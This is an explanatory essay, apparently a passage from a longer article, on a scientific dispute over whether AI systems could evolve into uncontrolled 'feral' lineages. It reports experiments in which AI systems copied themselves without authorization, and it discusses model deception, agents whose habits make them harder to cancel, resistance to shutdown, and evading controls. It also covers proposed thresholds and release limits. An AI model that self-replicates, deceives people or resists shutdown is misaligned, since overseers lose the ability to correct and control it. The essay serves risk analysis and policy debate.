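Boudry set out his objections in *Domesticated, not feral*, a letter to the journal that had published the warning. Müller and colleagues replied on 2 July 2026 that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because developers have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour. Such tests can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures.

Suppose a system fails dangerously once in every 100,000 tasks. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failure at all. If customers then give copies of the system ten million tasks a day, the copies will fail dangerously about 100 times a day. Dog breeders can also miss rare dangerous behaviour, but a dog that bites without warning usually injures one person, and its owner can then stop it from breeding. The limits of testing are therefore a strong objection to relying on breeders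 when a single failure could be disastrous, but a much weaker one when people can correct failures as they appear.

They also disagree about deception. Boudry argues that current models mostly seem deceptive because they are good at continuing stories. If somebody describes a rogue AI, the model writes what a rogue AI would say, just as it would write declarations of love for a romance. He thinks a real desire for dominance would have to come from deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection. Developers also retrain models that behave deceptively, so deception currently seems to reduce a model's fitness.

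Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives a system leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training. They are right that the origin makes little difference to the victim. A model that has learned to imitate a swindler can take somebody's money, and an agent can break into a computer without inheriting a desire for power. But Boudry is also right about fitness. If developers keep finding deceptive models and withdrawing them, selection will work against deception, at least the kinds they can detect.

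In discussing how near the danger is, Müller and colleagues cite recent experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorization, though they say this is not yet a result of evolution. The experiments make one condition for feral AI, the ability to self-copy, more plausible. A lasting population would also have to keep finding computers to run on, escape removal and pass on useful differences, and successful copying in an experiment doesn't show that AI systems can do all this.

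Müller and colleagues had warned of a "Wuhan moment" for AI in their original article. Boudry objected that the coronavirus behind the COVID-19 pandemic came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, while AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues accept this difference, but say they meant that scientists already knew how a new animal disease might reach people, and that stricter regulation could have limited those routes. The comparison therefore supports acting early, but it isn't evidence that a dangerous AI system is about to evolve.

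Boudry thinks feral AI will plausibly appear at some point, either by accident or because somebody releases it deliberately, but he doesn't expect it to end the world. He compares it with computer viruses, some of which alter their own code to avoid detection. Antivirus companies have been adapting to new viruses for decades, and neither side has won permanently. He expects well-behaved AI systems to help hunt down feral ones.

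The record of computer viruses is encouraging, but most of them are programs that people wrote and modified, and they don't vary enough to evolve on their own. Feral AI might change faster. It might also be easier to find, because a large model needs expensive hardware and a lot of electricity, while a virus can run unnoticed on an ordinary laptop.

Boudry adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. But a fungus that infects frogs and other amphibians has probably wiped out about 90 species. It can survive the loss of one host species because it also lives on others, whereas a parasite with only one host species usually dies out along with it. AI systems currently depend on people to run power stations and replace broken equipment, so a feral system that destroyed civilization would probably destroy itself too. This dependence would not necessarily prevent such an outcome,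 because selection has no foresight, as the example of the insects that ate seedlings showed.

### Parts, agents and lineages

An animal has to survive as a whole to breed, so natural selection favours almost anything that keeps it alive. The engineer Eric Drexler argues that AI developers instead select parts of systems, such as parameters and designs, for how well they perform tasks. A parameter change that improves a model's answers is useful to the developer even if it doesn't help the model last.

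This is a good reason not to assume that AI systems will want to preserve themselves just because animals do, but it applies best to a model that answers a question and then stops. Companies also sell agents that keep memories and tools for long periods. A customer who renews one agent and cancels another is selecting between whole agents. If an agent's habits made it harder to cancel, and its successors inherited those habits, selection would act on something much more like an animal.

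Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to look for this transition. They think the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to enforce until somebody turns it into things that people can measure. As well as asking how capable a model is, they would ask, "Can this system become a lineage?" They propose assessing five properties:

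1. Whether the system can copy itself or start new instances on its own.
2. Whether changes to its memory, instructions, tools or code persist.
3. Whether it has ways of producing new variants, such as rewriting itself.
4. Whether rewards, tests, market success or evading controls favour some variants over others.
5. Whether it can reach outside resources, such as web browsers and cloud computers.

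A chatbot that forgets each conversation and can't use other programs has very little of this. The Darwin Gödel Machine clearly has the second, third and fourth properties, but it runs in an isolated environment and researchers can stop it. An agent with the same three properties that could also rent its own computers would be a very different case. Rana and Singh mention recent work on an agent that improves its own instructions, skills and memory during a continuous run, so some systems may acquire several of these properties after their developers have finished testing.

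Rana and Singh also suggest limits on release. Developers would not let systems acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision. They would give each variant a revocable signature, test whether it still shut down properly in unfamiliar conditions, and record the descent of an agent's instructions, memories and tools. These proposals are more practical than a general warning about evolution, although Rana and Singh don't say how much variation or persistence would be too much. A revocable signature would do little to control published weights, because anyone who has them could run software that ignores it.

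Müller and his co-authors would go further and, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, want centralized human control over the reproduction of AI systems to be "absolute and complete". Such control follows from their argument about resistance, but it would be very difficult to achieve because so many people already have copies of published models.

### What would settle the disagreement

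Boudry agrees with Müller and his co-authors more than the title of his letter suggests. They all accept that AI systems can evolve and that selection by people differs from blind selection. They also agree that it would be dangerous for AI systems to reproduce and evolve without human control, and they want to prevent it. Boudry's optimism depends on companies, customers and regulators continuing to choose well, so it doesn't support the idea that undirected selection would remove dangerous systems.

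Some observations could help settle their remaining disagreement about how close an ecosystem is. A single escaped copy would show that containment had failed, but not that blind selection had begun. A population that persisted for many generations without anyone maintaining it would be stronger evidence, if inherited differences affected which copies survived. If the copies left after each clean-up were also harder to find than those left after the previous one, this would strongly support Müller and his co-authors. If defenders kept removing escaped systems before they could spread or change much, Boudry's comparison with computer viruses would look right.

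Models still under human control could provide evidence too. Boudry would expect deception and resistance to shutdown to become less common as developers select against them. Müller and his co-authors would expect control to become harder as cognitive ability increases. Comparing successive models could distinguish between these predictions, but only with evidence from ordinary use or from tests that the models don't recognize as tests.

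It would also help to know who makes the decisions. If an AI system proposes a thousand variants, tests them and keeps ten, and an engineer approves all ten without looking closely, the engineer is officially in charge but has done very little of the selecting. Records of each variant's ancestors, and of who or what chose to keep it, would show how often this happens. Only the developers can keep these records for models still in training.
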